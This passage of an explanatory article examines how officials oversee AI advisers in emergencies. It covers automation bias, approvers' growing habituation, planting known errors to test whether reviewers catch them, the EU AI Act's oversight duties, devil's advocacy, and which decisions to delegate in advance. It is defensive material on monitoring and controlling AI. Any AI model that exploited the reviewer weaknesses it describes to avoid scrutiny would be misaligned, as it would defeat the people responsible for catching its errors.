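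They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of rounds, about as often as the public. This probably exaggerates the cadets' distrust, because the figure seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet and there was nothing to change. It is based on 516 rounds, nearly all of the roughly 524 easier rounds that should have had any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, since four of the nine versions of a round used an AI).

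In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on the AI, largely in cases where its prediction was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 122 questions on which confidence was low, the kind a system might hand over to a person. Seeing the AI's two best answers helped participants when it was right, but gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong. The researchers did not find this pattern when participants answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers. An emergency office could copy this by asking an officer "Is the bridge open?" instead of "Do you approve this route?"

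### What months of approving do to people

Experiments are usually short, but approvers may do the job for years. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval rates for code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient towards all code.

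Reviewers who comment less on an AI's code may have stopped looking carefully, or the code may have improved. Yu and colleagues think habit is the more likely explanation for the drop in comments, but they did not directly measure the code's quality. Similarly, if officers in an emergency office rejected only 1% of an AI's recommendations, the recommendations might be good, or the officers might have stopped checking them carefully.

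Planting errors is a good way to test whether officers catch an AI adviser's mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends mixing known bad outputs with real ones and measuring how many the reviewers catch. If officers catch only five of 20 planted errors, their low rejection rate is little evidence that the adviser is reliable. Exercises are the best place for these tests, because the system has to block the planted actions before they take effect, and reviewing them during a real flood would waste scarce time.

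### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act therefore covers competence and the power to refuse fairly well, but it sets no minimum time for a decision and does not generally require a person to approve each one.

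These duties are also not yet in force. They were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment published in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The delay covers AI used in law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes dispatching ambulances and fire engines, but it may not cover a minister asking a general chatbot whether to evacuate a city. Systems used only for military or national security purposes are exempt.

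American military policy doesn't require a person to approve every strike. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive covers weapons, so it offers little guidance on software that recommends a target to someone who then gives the order. Even its scope is open to dispute because, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

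In June, Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the president had directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but the panel's vote does not make them law.

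The British government has made the broadest demand. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" that he wants in an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. The first is that AI does what people want, and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others are openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and preventing bad actors from getting AI.

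Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. His statement, a non-binding call for agreement, does not discuss officials who approve advice in a crisis. Still, its first guardrail is harder to meet than a requirement for a signature, because an officer with 90 seconds may be able to step in but unable to tell that anything is wrong.

### Getting a second view

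The simplest safeguard is for officials to form their own view before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this alongside two milder methods: making people wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer and showing it only on request. These methods reduced overreliance compared with giving people the answer and an explanation, but people tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

The main drawback of this method is the time it takes. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) notes that giving the AI's advice afterwards can slow people down. If it adds three minutes to each six-minute check in the flood example, the three officers can check 20 recommendations an hour instead of 30. But skipping the step could make officers rely more on the AI. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medicine, cites studies in which people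 did so when they had little time to look at a case beforehand. An office could reserve the method for its few largest decisions, such as whether to evacuate at all.

An official can also order someone to argue against the AI's recommendation. Psychologists and management researchers were testing this practice, known as devil's advocacy, long before modern AI. In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that groups using it made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. But people in the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy also worked better than relying on an expert's advice alone, which is the closest comparison to relying on an unchallenged AI adviser.

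Sincere dissent seems to work better still. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that a person who really disagreed led groups to more original ideas than one who was playing a part. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that real disagreement was also better at stopping groups from looking mainly for evidence that supported their own side. Neither study tested AI advice in a disaster, but they suggest that an official should first ask who already doubts the plan, and assign the role of dissenter only if nobody does. The dissenter needs protection afterwards, even though the debate may take just ten minutes.

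### Keeping the ability to refuse

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends training everyone in the military who operates an AI adviser, with exams for those involved in lethal operations. It also recommends regularly certifying whole units, which makes sense because both the software and the staff change. Each unit would have an officer who records the system's flaws and the users' mistakes.

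The cadets' results offer some support for training, and the pathologists' results suggest that experience in the task itself also matters. But certification doesn't give an officer who has only 90 seconds any more time. It also takes staff away from other work, which a large army can manage much more easily than a county office with one employee.

Skills fade without practice, so SAPEA recommends training crisis staff to use non-AI tools as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. An office can go further and hold an exercise with the system switched off. This may reveal unnoticed problems, for instance that the only current list of shelters is inside the AI product. The work will be slower that day, so a quiet week is the best time for it. If the office can't spare a day even then, it probably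 depends heavily on the system.

Limits on use address a different problem, which is that staff may gradually come to use an adviser for decisions that nobody meant to give it. CSET wants commanders to set the time, place and context in which staff may use a system. A flood agency might authorise its adviser for one river basin for 72 hours, after which a named official would have to renew the permission. The permission could run out at a bad moment, and renewal could become a formality, but someone would at least have to ask every three days whether the system was still helping.

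A government also needs a replacement it has already tested, since even the Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude. Every few months, an agency could put last month's questions to a second system and check that its staff can use the answers. It would have to pay for a second contract and keep its data in a form both systems can read. This would prepare the agency in case a supplier withdraws its system or a leader bans it, though the second system might share many of the first one's errors.

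### When waiting costs lives

The strongest objection to all these safeguards is that they take time, and in some crises people die while officials check. Suppose 80 out of 100 automatic flash-flood warnings are correct. In a real flood, waiting ten minutes for approval causes two extra deaths on average, while a false warning causes 0.1 deaths, mostly through road accidents. Over 100 warnings, requiring human approval would cause 160 deaths and prevent two at most. These numbers are invented, but they would have to change a great deal before approval saved more lives than it lost.

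A person's judgement can also be worse than the machine's. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this.

This objection is convincing for some decisions. The best response is to delegate those decisions in advance, while people have time to argue about them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would automate actions that are low-risk and reversible, and keep human review for those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact. In a crisis, the cost of waiting matters as well:

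| Decision | If approval comes too late | If the system is wrong | Delegate in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop trains when sensors detect a strong earthquake | A train may derail within seconds | Delays | Yes |
| Send a flash-flood warning to phones | People lose time to escape | Unnecessary alarm and some loss of trust | Yes, with a limit on repeated warnings |
| Disconnect a hacked office computer | The attack may spread | One person cannot work for an hour | Yes, but not for equipment that keeps patients alive |
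| Open floodgates that protect one district by flooding another | Both districts may flood | People lose their homes or die | No, but officials can agree on the criteria beforehand |
| Board or attack a foreign ship | The ship may escape | A war may start | No |

Delegation moves human control to before the crisis. A city council that lets a system send flood warnings should choose the trigger, test it against past floods and set a date when the permission expires. The council then answers for the result instead of the duty officer. Someone must still be able to suspend the arrangement, since an attacker might feed the sensors false readings.

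There is little direct evidence about how well a division of labour like this works. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. In those three, people and AI together did better than either alone, but the difference could easily have been chance. Delegation suits emergencies better than crises, because people can only write a good rule for a situation they have foreseen. A system might send the first flood warning by itself, but if the flood followed an attack on a dam, people would still have to decide how to respond to the attacker.

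### Questions to ask before adopting an AI adviser

An official who is considering such a system could begin with these questions:

- How many recommendations will it make in the busiest hour, and how long does a proper check take?
- What information can approvers use that did not come from the system?
- What happens to an officer who refuses a recommendation that later proves right?
- How many planted errors did approvers catch in the last exercise?
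- Which decisions can the system take without approval, who agreed to that, and when does the permission expire?
- Who can switch it off at three in the morning?
- When did staff last manage an exercise without it?
- How long would it take to replace, and has anyone tried?
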